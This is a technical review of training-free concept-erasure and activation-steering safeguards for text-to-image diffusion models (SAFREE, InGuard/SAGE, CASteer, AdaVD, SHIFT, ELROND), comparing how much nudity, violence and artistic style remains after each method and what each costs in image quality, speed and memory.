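SAFREE starts from a list of keywords for the unwanted concept. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) ran it with 17 phrases for nudity, including "Pornography" and "Erotic Art", but only four for violence: "bleeding", "suffering", "with a gun" and "horror". The embeddings of these phrases form the columns of the matrix C and span the unsafe subspace.

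The next step is to find the trigger tokens, the words in the prompt that pull it towards that subspace. For each token i, the program averages the vectors of all the other tokens and measures how far this average, a_i, lies from the unsafe subspace:

d_i = ‖(I − P_C)a_i‖

where I − P_C is the matrix that projects out the unsafe subspace.

A large distance means that removing the token would move the prompt further from the unsafe concept. SAFREE treats a token as a trigger if its distance is more than 1% above the mean of the other tokens' distances. For example, suppose a prompt has four tokens with distances of 10.0, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.4. The first three average 10.0, so the threshold for the last token is 10.1 and it counts as a trigger. The other three fall below their thresholds.

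Yoon and colleagues found that prompts from one of the harder test sets tended to lie closer to the nudity subspace than everyday captions did, and that the images generated from them got higher nudity scores. This supports using distance to judge a whole prompt, but the trigger test compares the words of a prompt only with each other. If several words contribute equally to an unsafe meaning, the test may not flag any of them. A word in a harmless prompt can also exceed the 1% threshold.

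### From the edited prompt to the picture

SAFREE changes only the trigger tokens, using the two projections described earlier: out of the unsafe subspace, then back into the prompt's own space.

The program doesn't use this filtered prompt throughout generation. It compares the original embedding p with the projected embedding p_proj and calculates

t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p_proj))

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It uses the filtered prompt for step numbers up to t′, rounded to a whole number, and the original prompt for the rest. The more the projection changes the prompt, the higher t′ is, but the range is narrow. The formula gives 5 if the projection changes nothing, 7 if the two embeddings are at right angles, and never more than 9. Yoon and colleagues used 100 steps in their speed tests, so by this formula most steps would run on the original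 prompt.

The final adjustment changes the network's image features. The program computes these features with both the original and the filtered prompt, then uses a Fourier transform to separate broad variation across the picture, such as layout and colour, from fine detail. Where the filtered prompt gives a stronger broad component than the original, the program scales that component down. This is meant to suppress unsafe content without over-smoothing the picture.

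### How much nudity remains

Researchers designed the four harder sets, labeled A to D in the table, to find prompts on which safeguards fail. The table shows the percentage of prompts that produced nudity without and with SAFREE.

| Test set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.7 → 38.4 | 70.9 → 28.5 | 71.5 → 27.1 |
| B | 83.1 → 11.4 | 53.2 → 24.1 | 64.6 → 43.0 |
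| C | 95.7 → 58.5 | 50.1 → 16.9 | 52.8 → 16.5 |
| D | 69.7 → 28.2 | 34.5 → 24.6 | 59.8 → 30.2 |

SAFREE lowered the rate in all twelve cases, including on Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer, so the method doesn't depend on a U-Net. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it had a lower rate on every set than the strongest version of Safe Latent Diffusion, whose rates were between 47.9% and 83.7%. MACE, which changes the model's weights, had rates of only 7.6% to 18.3%, but it changed harmless pictures more. Its FID was 52.24, compared with 36.35 for SAFREE. FID here measures how much the safeguard changed the output, because Yoon and colleagues computed it against the original model's images instead of photographs.

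Yoon and colleagues also tested whether projection works better than replacing the trigger tokens with blanks. Without the timing rule or frequency adjustment, projection left 41.7% on set A and blanking left 43.0%. On set C, blanking did better, leaving 51.2% compared with 59.7% for projection and 58.5% for the full method. Projection gave slightly better image quality, with an FID of 36.5 compared with 37.6 for blanking. Most of the reduction in nudity therefore seems to come from finding the right tokens rather than from what replaces them.

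The other two components partly compensate for each other. Adding only the timing rule raised the rate on set A from 41.7% to 46.1%, as expected if the original prompt brings back some of the concept. Adding only the frequency adjustment worsened FID to 42.2. With both, the rate on set A was 38.4% and FID was 36.4.

Other researchers have found more nudity remaining. On set B, Yoon and colleagues reported 11.4%, *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports 27.8%, and *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports 64%. All three used Stable Diffusion 1.4, and their rates for the unmodified model were much closer together, at 83%, 80% and 92%. Differences in detector settings could still explain part of the gap if SAFREE produces many borderline images. On sets C and D, *Decoupled Safety Control* reports 60.1% and 35.3%,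 which is closer to the original results.

### Artistic styles and speed

To test the removal of Van Gogh's style, Yoon and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, to choose the artist of each image from five names. It recognised Van Gogh in 95% of the original model's images and 35% of SAFREE's. Random guessing would give 20%. For the other four artists, recognition fell from 95% to 85%. Na and colleagues repeated the test and got similar results, with recognition falling from 100% to 45% for Van Gogh and from 89% to 75% for the others.

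GPT-4o could still identify most of the other artists, but the images in their styles had changed considerably. The average LPIPS difference from the original model's images was 0.31 for the other artists and 0.42 for Van Gogh. UCE, a closed-form weight edit, changed the other artists' images by only 0.05, but it failed to remove Van Gogh's style, which GPT-4o still recognised 95% of the time.

SAFREE needs no training, but it adds time to every image, about 45% in two comparisons. Yoon and colleagues measured 9.85 seconds per image with SAFREE, compared with 6.78 for a model with edited weights. Na and colleagues measured 23.2 seconds for a batch of four, compared with 15.8 for the unmodified model, and memory use rose from 8.2 to 13.6 GB.

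### Predicted categories and partial projection

*InGuard*, from a team at Alibaba, keeps the search for trigger tokens but first checks whether a prompt needs projection. A small classifier uses the text embedding to grade the prompt from 0 to 5 for pornography and for gore, and to detect five protected characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. The system blocks the most explicit prompts, leaves harmless ones unchanged, and sends those in between to its projection component, SAGE (Soft-gated Asymmetric Guardrail for Embeddings).

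SAGE has 34 keywords in English and Chinese, but builds the subspace only from those in the predicted categories. For a prompt about Elsa, it uses only her name in the two languages, plus the pornography or gore keywords if the classifier detects any of that content. It then leaves out one token at a time, as SAFREE does, and divides each token's distance by the mean of the others to get a ratio r_i. This ratio determines how much to change the token's vector p_i:

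γ_i = sigmoid((r_i − 1 − α)/τ)

new p_i = (1 − γ_i)p_i + γ_i p̂_i

Here p̂_i is the fully projected vector, α sets the threshold, and τ, which has separate values above and below the threshold, sets how gradual the transition is. At SAFREE's threshold of 1.01, a token with a ratio of 1.009 keeps its original vector, while one with a ratio of 1.011 gets the full projection. With the same threshold, SAGE would move both about halfway, unless τ is very small.

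SAGE also reverses the order of SAFREE's two projections. Suppose the unsafe direction is the horizontal axis, the prompt's vectors span the line through (0.6, 0.8), and a trigger token is at (3, 4). SAFREE first removes the horizontal part, giving (0, 4), and then projects back onto the line, giving (1.92, 2.56), which restores 1.92 of the 3 units it had removed. SAGE projects onto the line first, which changes nothing because (3, 4) is already on it, and then removes the horizontal part, giving (0, 4). Blending can still leave some of the concept. For example, with γ_i = 0.5, the final vector is (1.5, 4). SAGE uses its edited prompt at every denoising step, so the original prompt can't reintroduce the concept later.

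*InGuard* compares the two methods on five recent open-weight models, using prompts that a multimodal language model wrote from real images. The table covers only prompts that the classifier flagged. "Made safe" is the share of originally unsafe images that became safe, and "disturbed" is the share of harmless requests whose image no longer matched the prompt.

| Model | Made safe, SAFREE | Made safe, SAGE | Disturbed, SAFREE | Disturbed, SAGE |
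|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| InternVL-U | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |

SAGE did better on both measures for every model, but about a third to 70% of the unsafe images remained unsafe. The experiment tested SAGE as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing categories, partial projection or the new order. The team set α separately for each model and category.

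The complete InGuard system produced a safe outcome for 97.9% to 98.8% of prompts, compared with 44% to 57% with no safeguard. Blocked requests count as safe. InGuard also includes a detector that checks the image about halfway through generation and stops the process if it finds a problem. A conventional system that filtered prompts and finished images, without projection, reached 97.0% to 98.8%, so projection added little to overall safety in this comparison. Its main benefit is that some users get a safe picture instead of a refusal. InGuard blocked or altered 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for the conventional system, although better classification probably accounts for some of that difference.

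### What a list of keywords misses

A longer list of keywords does not always give better protection. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with keywords for different kinds of harm. They measured the share of 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts that produced harmful images.

| Keywords | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.2% | 52.8% |
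| Sexual content | 32.6% | 34.6% |
| Violence | 68.8% | 22.0% |
| Hate | 72.6% | 41.0% |
| Hate and sexual content | 41.0% | 31.0% |
| All categories | 63.0% | 26.6% |

Projecting prompts away from keywords for sexual content halved the harmful rate on sexual prompts, but adding the keywords for all the other categories removed nearly all of the benefit. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to safety directions that conflict and partly cancel each other. That is a good explanation for Safe Latent Diffusion, which merges all its keywords into one direction. Its harmful rate on the same prompts rose from 3.2% with only the sexual keywords to 48.8% with all of them.

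Cancellation is a less convincing explanation for SAFREE, because each keyword has its own column in C, and projecting out a larger subspace removes everything that projecting out the smaller one would. The cause is probably in another step. For example, adding keywords changes the distances, so the trigger test may select different tokens. With more keywords, the projection back into the prompt's space may also restore more of the concept. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

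As a remedy, Xiang and colleagues propose choosing one category for each prompt. They project the prompt out of each category's subspace and pick the category that leaves the shortest vector, since that subspace contained the most of the prompt. This helps, but much of the harmful content remains. Compared with ordinary SAFREE, the share of harmful images fell from 20.0% to 18.9% on the full I2P set, and from 41.5% to 37.5%, from 24.2% to 17.5% and from 14.2% to 11.8% on three other sets.

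Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that SAFREE can fail on implicit prompts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeRoPE* that predefined labels also miss risks that arise from combinations of words. For FLUX.1, they select certain attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) and build a separate unsafe subspace for each from its own query and key vectors. They still need a collection of unsafe phrases to find these subspaces, so the method only reduces the dependence on text labels. InGuard also has a finite list, and its classifier can select only one protected character per prompt, even if the scene contains several.

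Keywords can also stop matching the concept after someone edits the model. Shin and colleagues applied SAFREE to four versions of a model already trained to avoid nudity with a method called DUO. The share of safe images on set B rose in two versions, from 89.7% to 93.7% and from 44.2% to 56.8%, but fell in the other two, from 92.6% to 84.2% and from 71.6% to 68.4%. DUO had weakened the model's response to explicit words, but the model could still generate nudity from other embeddings.

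Replacing the 17 phrases with a single embedding learned from unsafe images raised the share of safe images to between 94.7% and 99.0% in all four versions. However, this method requires a set of unsafe images, and it moved the output further from the original model's. SAFER also derives its subspace from images, while TEA retrains the text encoder.

*Decoupled Safety Control* keeps SAFREE's keywords but adds a correction that it adjusts as the image forms. At each step, it estimates how much the unsafe and harmless parts of the prompt overlap, and strengthens, weakens or drops the added correction accordingly. This reduced the remaining nudity from 27.8% to 2.5% on set B, from 60.1% to 16.7% on set C and from 35.3% to 13.7% on set D.

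Na and colleagues dispense with the keyword subspace. At selected steps, they predict the finished image, score its safety with a function g, and move the text embedding c in the direction that improves the score:

c ← c + ρ∇_c g(x̂₀)

where x̂₀ is the predicted image and ρ sets the size of the change. On set B, this gave 79% safe images in about the same time as SAFREE, which gave 36%, but it needed 45.4 GB of memory instead of 13.6. For nudity, the researchers used the NudeNet detector both to guide the images and to judge them, which favours their method, though they also ran tests with a different classifier.

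### The cost to harmless prompts

Four groups tested SAFREE on everyday captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and all found that the images matched their prompts slightly less well. The CLIP score, which measures this match, fell from 31.3 to 31.1 in Yoon and colleagues' tests, from 31.38 to 30.98 in *Decoupled Safety Control*, from 31.43 to 30.53 in *When Safety Collides*, and from 31.96 to 30.27 in Na and colleagues' tests.

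The results for image quality differ more. *Decoupled Safety Control* found almost no change in FID, from 25.04 to 25.29. Na and colleagues found that FID worsened from 23.22 to 28.39, the worst result among the ten safety methods they compared.

SAFREE's trigger test probably causes some of this damage, because it can select prompt words that are far from the unsafe subspace. The choice of keywords can add to the damage. The nudity list that Shin and colleagues used includes "Sexual Orientation" and "Sexual Attraction", neither of which describes nudity. Projecting them out could weaken harmless prompts, such as those about a gay couple.

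InGuard avoids most such changes by skipping projection for prompts that its classifier labels harmless. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, depending on the model, but InGuard often only projects a flagged prompt, which may leave the requested picture intact.

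## How well does steering the network's activations remove a concept?

Steering changes the denoising network's activations while it generates an image, so it can act even on concepts that the prompt only implies. Editing the prompt doesn't prevent the network from adding these. In one test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts, steering reduced the number of exposed body parts detected in the images from 646 to 7. It works less well on broad categories such as hate and on small objects such as glasses.

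### A learned vector in the bottleneck

An early method works in h-space, at the U-Net's bottleneck. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, learned one vector per concept without labels or an outside classifier. To find a vector for "female", they generated 1,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a woman". They added noise to these images and had the frozen network estimate the noise given only "a photo of a person", with a vector c added at the bottleneck. Training adjusted c to minimise

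‖ε − ε_θ(x_t⁺, t, y⁻, c)‖²

where x_t⁺ is the noisy image of a woman, y⁻ is the prompt that leaves out her gender, and ε is the added noise. Nothing else can change, so c has to supply the information missing from the prompt. The same c serves every step. Later papers call the method SDID.

Li and colleagues found that adding an "anti-sexual" vector suppresses nudity better than subtracting a vector for sexual content. They generated images of "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt, then learned a vector that reproduces those images without the negative prompt. Adding this vector makes the people in the pictures more likely to be clothed. Subtracting the vector that best adds a concept is therefore not always the best way to remove it.

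A single vector for "safety" was hard to learn, and vectors for abstract concepts such as hate damaged image quality. The final version adds only the anti-sexual vector and a similar anti-violence vector. On I2P, it reduced the share of images that NudeNet or Q16 classed as inappropriate from 41% to 27%. Safe Latent Diffusion alone reduced it to 20%, and the two methods together reduced it to 16%, so the vectors catch some content that Safe Latent Diffusion misses. The vectors raised FID on everyday captions from 14.09 to 15.98, compared with 19.35 for Safe Latent Diffusion.

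A later comparison by Yoon and colleagues probably mixes two different measures. It gives an I2P rate of 0.270 for SDID and 0.178 for the unmodified model. The 0.178 is the share of prompts that produced nudity, while 0.27 is the rate that Li and colleagues reported for all seven categories of inappropriate content, where the unmodified model's rate was 0.41. If the measures do differ, the comparison is not evidence that SDID increases nudity.

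### Reflecting the cross-attention outputs

CASteer (Gaintseva and colleagues) steers the outputs of the cross-attention layers along the average difference between the outputs for paired prompts, such as "a girl on a beach" and "a girl on a beach, nudity". It averages each output over all image patches to get one direction s for each layer and step. During generation, it applies the clipped reflection described earlier to each patch separately.

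A patch's component along s indicates whether the concept is forming there. In a picture of Snoopy, it was high at the patches that became Snoopy and low elsewhere, and in a picture of a dog it was low everywhere. The edit can therefore target the patches where the concept is forming, unlike a bottleneck vector that makes the same change to every image.

Measuring the component also matters for image quality. When the researchers instead subtracted a fixed amount of s, a small amount left their test character almost intact. Doubling it still removed little of the character, and in a nudity test it raised FID on everyday captions to 55, from 14 for the unmodified model.

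On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the clipped edit reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P from 646 to 7, and the unclipped version left 12. ESD, which retrains the network, left 121, and the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion left 212. Of the original 646 detections, 342 were armpits, bellies and feet. Without these, the count fell from 304 to 7, a reduction of 98%. Liu and colleagues showed that NudeNet misses many nude images, so the real number remaining could be higher.

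FID improved slightly, from 14.04 to 13.02, and the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 31.09. Everyday images therefore kept their general quality, although these averages don't show whether each picture stayed the same.

The researchers used GPT-4o to check whether images were in a given artist's style. After CASteer removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o recognized it in 25% of the images requested in that style, down from 95%, compared with 35% for SAFREE. For four other famous artists, recognition fell from 95% to 86%, and the images changed by an average LPIPS of 0.30. Both results were about the same as SAFREE's. For the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan, CASteer reduced recognition from 80% to 5%, compared with 40% for SAFREE.

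### How far to push

Gaintseva and colleagues removed concept directions from cross-attention and counted how often the concept still appeared, which the h-space studies did not do. They varied β, the multiple of the concept's component that the edit subtracts. They used SDXL, with directions taken from SDXL-Turbo, a distilled version trained to produce an image in very few steps.

Plain projection (β = 1) set the nudity component of every cross-attention output to zero at every step, but NudeNet still found 86 exposed body parts, compared with 282 for the unmodified model. Reflection (β = 2), which reverses the component's sign, reduced the count to 27. The direction evidently did not contain everything the network uses to generate nudity, and reversing the component compensated for part of what was missing. Directions taken from the full model might have been more accurate, so the experiment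 doesn't rule out that a single direction could be enough.

A steering strength (β) that preserves image quality in one model can degrade it in another. With clipping, raising β to 4 reduced the SDXL count to 10 and left FID almost unchanged. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, FID worsened from 13.0 at β = 2 to 20.1 at β = 3 and 36.5 at β = 4.

### Where to steer

Steering any single cross-attention layer of SDXL had almost no visible effect. Steering only the last 36 layers removed Van Gogh's style completely, according to GPT-4o. It also changed other artists' images less than steering all the layers, with an average LPIPS of 0.12 instead of 0.19. Steering only the last 36 layers worked much less well on a cartoon character. This may be because late layers are enough to change colour and texture, but removing a character also requires changes to earlier layers that affect its shape.

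Gaintseva and colleagues chose cross-attention because the prompt enters there. But nearly all I2P prompts imply their unsafe content without naming it, and other layers may matter more for details that a prompt leaves open. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for such layers. They generated images from the prompt "a photo of a person", labelled each image with a classifier, and trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict the label.

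In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes for gender were more accurate after self-attention layers, where image patches exchange information, than after cross-attention layers. This may be because the prompt contains no word for gender, so the starting noise favours one gender and self-attention makes the parts of the picture consistent. Both kinds of probe were most accurate near the bottleneck.

The researchers also tested steering, since a layer where a probe can read a concept isn't necessarily a good place to steer. They used each probe's weights as a steering vector and measured fairness discrepancy, the distance between the mix of people generated and a target mix, where zero is a perfect match. For gender, steering after self-attention reduced the discrepancy from the unmodified model's 0.564 to 0.085, while steering the same blocks after cross-attention reduced it to 0.365. Steering after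 self-attention also worked better for age and race.

The next table compares the full method, which steers two to four self-attention layers, with SDID's bottleneck vectors.

| Attribute | Unmodified model | SDID | Selected self-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.305 | 0.087 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.052 | 0.133 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.175 | 0.266 |

SDID came closer to the target for age and race, but its images differed more from the originals for all three attributes. The comparison is approximate because Zaleska and colleagues took SDID's scores from another paper and chose their own method's steering strength separately for each task.

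Zaleska and colleagues also steered SDXL's images of "the USA president" towards Barack Obama. Steering the 20 most readable of its 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 83% of images. Steering all 70 succeeded in 91% but changed the pictures much more, while steering 20 random layers succeeded in 51%. The choice of layers may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Gaintseva and colleagues, who got wildly abnormal images when they steered outside the cross-attention layers. Zaleska and colleagues also saw severe damage when they steered all the self-attention layers or the least readable ones.

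Zaleska and colleagues then compared the activations for generated people who happened to be male with those for people requested as "a man". A probe could tell the two sets apart 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For younger people, the figure was 89%. A direction learned from explicit prompts might therefore miss a concept that appears without being requested. For gender, vectors from either kind of prompt reduced the discrepancy to about 0.09, so the difference mattered little. Zaleska and colleagues did not test removing nudity or other unsafe content.

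### Projecting the values

AdaVD, the method in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, edits the value vectors inside cross-attention instead of the layer's output. The keys mainly affect where a word acts in the picture, and the values affect what appears there. Editing only the values should therefore remove a concept while disturbing the layout less.

AdaVD needs no image pairs. To erase Van Gogh, it takes the text embedding of "gogh", which already contains information from "van". Each layer converts this embedding into a value vector, and the program removes that vector's direction from the values of every token in the user's prompt except the start marker. It multiplies the amount removed by

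δ = s / (1 + e^(−p(cos − ε)))

where cos is the cosine similarity between the token's value and the concept's value, s sets the maximum, p sets how sharply δ rises, and ε is a threshold. At the threshold, δ is half its maximum. Tokens with little similarity to the concept therefore change only slightly, which protects unrelated prompts.

A cross-attention output is a weighted sum of values, so removing a direction from every value also removes it from the output. AdaVD and CASteer therefore act at nearly the same place in the network. They differ mainly in where the direction comes from and how much of it they remove.

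On Stable Diffusion 1.4, AdaVD lowered the CLIP score for Van Gogh prompts from 29.2 to 24.9, about the same as SPM, the rank-one adapter, but it changed Monet-style images far less (an FID of 2.7 against the original model's images, versus 32.3 for SPM). AdaVD was weaker at removing Monet's style, lowering the score from 29.0 to 26.3. A negative prompt lowered it to 24.5 but drastically changed the other artists' images. When erasing Snoopy, AdaVD changed images of Mickey Mouse much less (FID 5.7) than CASteer did in a similar test (about 90).

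AdaVD took 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.9 seconds for models with edited weights. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) extends AdaVD to FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 by projecting the values of text tokens but not image tokens. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) describes AdaVD's original edit as a rank-one projection for each token, which removes a single direction.

### Steering a transformer's text stream

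FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention layers, so CASteer doesn't apply directly. *SHIFT* steers the first 19 of FLUX.1's 57 blocks. These 19 blocks keep text and image tokens in separate streams but let them attend to each other. *SHIFT* changes the text stream after each one, and attention carries the change into the image.

Where the correction is applied matters because each block adds an update R to the vector X that enters it. Suppose that for one number in a text token, X is 2 without the concept and 5 with it, and R is 1 without it and 2 with it. The block's output is then 3 without the concept and 7 with it. Correcting only the update, from 2 to 1, gives 5 + 1 = 6, which still includes the surplus of 3 that entered the block. Subtracting the difference between the two outputs, 4, gives 3. This correction is exact only for the pair of prompts used to compute the difference, and an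 average over many pairs approximates the correction needed for other prompts.

On FLUX.1 schnell, a distilled version that needs only four steps, steering after the block left 85 nudity detections with an FID of 32.3, while steering the attention output left 97 with an FID of 34.5. The size of the quality advantage is uncertain because the paper reports two very different FID scores, 33.9 and 68.7, for what appears to be the same attention-based setting.

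SHIFT computes a separate direction for each of the 512 text positions from average differences between paired prompts, with 135 pairs for nudity. In the attention-based version, these directions lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.3 to 15.9. Averaging them into one direction for all positions weakened the removal, lowering the score only to 22.8. Using the weights of a linear classifier as the direction did slightly worse, at 23.9. The classifier result fits the earlier point that a good direction for detecting a concept can be a poor one for removing it.

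The classifier does help to set the strength:

α = γ · η · c

Here γ is the base strength, and c is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the concept, clipped to the range 0 to 0.15. The classifier estimates the probability p that the concept is present in the current activations, and η is p/(1 − p), capped at 20. For example, with γ = 250, c = 0.04 and p = 0.5, the strength is 10. If p rises to 0.9, the strength rises to 90. The upper limit on c keeps the edit from changing too much of the picture, since an attempt to remove nudity could otherwise remove the whole person. SHIFT also steers the pooled CLIP vector.

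The researchers compute one direction per block and text position at the first step and use it for all four steps. Computing new directions for each step gave almost the same result. Their measurements show the concept's direction drifting in the later steps, but those steps matter less. Steering only the first two steps lowered Snoopy's CLIP score from 28.0 to 18.8, nearly as far as steering all four, while steering only the last two lowered it to 26.5. By the last step, the text stream has little influence on the picture.

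On schnell, SHIFT reduced NudeNet detections on I2P prompts from 612 to 105. The best competing method, which retrains the model, left 342. With SHIFT, detections of female breasts and genitals fell from 190 to 22, but detections of male breasts and genitals rose from 10 to 12. FID rose only from 31.63 to 31.91.

The directions also transferred to FLUX.1 dev, a slower version run with 28 steps. Directions from schnell reduced dev's detections from 605 to 156, and dev's own directions reduced them to 152. The advantage over other methods was much smaller on dev, where a closed-form weight edit left 173 detections.

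Most of this reduction came from prompts that don't name nudity, so the method does more than filter keywords. The researchers searched I2P for 133 patterns, including anatomical terms and misspellings, and found only 72 prompts that referred to nudity explicitly. On dev, steering worked better on these prompts, removing about 90% of the detections, compared with 73% for the other 4,631 prompts.

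Stronger steering removes more of the concept but also does more damage to other images. On schnell, a version without the prompt-similarity factor c left 112 detections at a base strength of 25, 85 at 30 and 52 at 35. The CLIP score on everyday captions was 31.6 for the unmodified model and fell to 31.4, 31.2 and 30.8 at those strengths.

The drawback is clearer with small objects. At the strongest setting tested, the share of images with glasses fell only from 93% to 52%, hats from 90% to 48%, and smiles from 72% to 47%. Tripling the strength roughly doubled the change outside the object's area, from an average LPIPS of 0.27 to 0.54. One likely reason is that text tokens have no fixed position in the picture, so changing them can't limit an edit to someone's face.

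### Comparing removal across models

CASteer and SHIFT used the same prompts, almost the same list of body parts, and the same NudeNet threshold of 0.6. The table includes results for SANA, a diffusion transformer with cross-attention, and for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which processes text and images jointly, as FLUX does. The SHIFT result for FLUX.1 dev uses directions from FLUX.1 schnell.

| Method | Model | Nudity detections | Reduction | FID |
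|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASteer | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 → 7 | 99% | 14.04 → 13.02 |
| CASteer | SDXL | 282 → 26 | 91% | 13.29 → 13.37 |
| CASteer | SANA | 91 → 2 | 98% | 22.65 → 23.51 |
| SHIFT | FLUX.1 schnell | 612 → 105 | 83% | 31.63 → 31.91 |
| SHIFT | FLUX.1 dev | 605 → 156 | 74% | 35.83 → 35.00 |
| SHIFT | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 267 → 29 | 89% | 28.29 → 27.60 |

CASteer's percentages are higher, but the tests used different models for the two methods. SHIFT's results range from 74% to 89% across models, so the choice of model may explain some of the gap. The FID scores can be compared only within a row, because CASteer's tests used 30,000 captions and SHIFT's used 5,000.

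To remove inappropriate content in general, Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the directions for all the categories in the I2P benchmark into one and used it on every prompt. The share of inappropriate images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell only from 48.9% to 25.6%. Sexual content fell most, from 60.2% to 20.7%, while hate fell from 44.2% to 29.0%. Safe Latent Diffusion did better on hate, at 22.5%, but worse overall, at 33.7%.

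*SHIFT* keeps a separate set of directions for each of the seven categories and adjusts the strength of each to the prompt. On schnell, this reduced the overall share from 40.6% to 14.0%, and the share for hate from 33.8% to 8.4%. It also lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 31.59 to 30.75, a considerably larger drop than for removing nudity alone. Prompts that combined several categories were no harder to make safe than prompts with only one.

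Averaging may explain CASteer's weaker result, depending on how similar the averaged directions are. If seven directions were all at right angles, reflecting along their average would leave 71% of each. Averaging would lose little if the directions were as similar as those for six inappropriate categories in FLUX.1, which have an average cosine similarity of 0.89, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 may differ. CASteer's direction for hate may also have been poor before averaging, because hateful images have no common appearance for a set of prompt pairs to isolate.

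## Is a visual concept one direction or a subspace of several?

Projecting Gaintseva and colleagues' single nudity direction out of SDXL left about 30% of the nudity detections, either because nudity occupies more than one direction or because their direction was inaccurate. Several removal methods assume the first explanation and delete a subspace instead of one direction. The evidence that a concept varies along many dimensions is good, but the evidence that removing it requires deleting more than one is weaker.

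### Presence and variation

Suppose each picture's activations consist of three numbers. The first is 1 if the picture contains a cat and 0 if it doesn't, and the other two describe the cat's breed and pose. One direction is enough to tell whether a picture contains a cat, but describing the cat's breed and pose takes two more. Deleting the first number may not remove all the information about whether a cat is present. If the other two numbers are always zero in pictures without a cat, a nonzero value in either one still shows that the picture contains a cat.

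The idea that a feature can need several dimensions comes partly from work on language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature irreducible if no change of axes can split it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. One example is the circle on which language models represent the days of the week. The horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle restrict each other, so they do not vary independently. Removing the horizontal coordinate still leaves the days at the top and bottom far apart.

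Hue, which also runs in a circle, is a plausible example in images. By contrast, a shape can have any combination of size and colour. Together, size and colour span a subspace, but by this definition they are separate features of the same object. A concept that spans several dimensions is therefore not necessarily irreducible.

### Concepts as subspaces of the score

*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) applies the subspace idea to image generation. It works with the score, which is the network's noise estimate with its sign reversed and its scale changed. The score points towards images that are more probable for the prompt.

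To find the subspace for artistic style, a researcher writes prompts with the same subject in different styles. The researcher computes their scores for the same noisy image and uses singular value decomposition to find the leading directions among the differences. If P_Z is the projection onto those directions, the following edit gives the picture described by prompt x the style of prompt x′:

s_new = (I − P_Z)s(x) + P_Z s(x′)

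The edit replaces the part of the score that concerns style and keeps the rest. This assumes that style can vary independently of the subject.

Bayes' rule limits how many dimensions such a subspace needs. Suppose a prompt leaves open which of k options will appear in the picture, and s_i is the score for option i. For a noisy image z, the prompt's score is

s(z) = Σ_i p(i | z) s_i(z)

where p(i | z) is the probability that z came from option i. These probabilities add up to 1, so every possible mixture of the options lies in a flat region of at most k − 1 dimensions. Ten painters' styles need up to nine dimensions. "Present" and "absent" are just two options, so they need only one.

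A concept's single direction changes with the noisy image and with the version of the concept that the prompt asks for. Negative guidance accounts for these changes by computing a new direction at every step, which methods that store a fixed direction can't do. A concept can therefore be one-dimensional at every step and still need several stored directions.

### Variation within one prompt

ELROND, the method of Skierś and colleagues, measures how many ways a picture can vary while the prompt stays the same. The researchers generate 10,000 images from a prompt such as "A picture of a monster" and compare them in pairs. They add noise to image A, have the network predict the clean image, and calculate how the vector for "monster" would have to change to move the prediction towards image B. Up to its sign, the answer is the gradient

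g = 2Jᵀ(ẑ_A − z_B)

where ẑ_A is the prediction, z_B is the latent of image B, and J describes how each number in the word's vector affects the prediction. If the word can't control a difference between the two images, Jᵀ turns that difference into zero. Principal component analysis of 10,000 such gradients then gives the main directions of variation.

To test the method, the researchers trained a small diffusion model on 100,000 images of simple shapes. They chose which attributes varied for each shape, so they knew the true number of dimensions. Colour counts as three dimensions, for red, green and blue. The last two columns show how much of the true subspace the method recovered and how much of the recovered subspace was correct.

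| Shape | Varying attributes | True dimensions | Estimated dimensions | True subspace recovered | Recovered subspace correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Colour | 3 | 3 | 96% | 96% |
| Triangle | Colour, size | 4 | 4 | 94% | 94% |
| Circle | Colour, size, position | 6 | 8 | 97% | 73% |

The researchers tested the two extra dimensions for the circle and found that they were real, not estimation errors. Moving the input along them changed the image six to nine times as much as moving it along random directions. The training inputs used only nine of the model's 64 input dimensions, so nothing in training determined how it would respond to the others. A trained network can evidently respond to directions that correspond to nothing in its training data. An unusual input might therefore bring back a removed concept through a direction that ordinary prompts never use.

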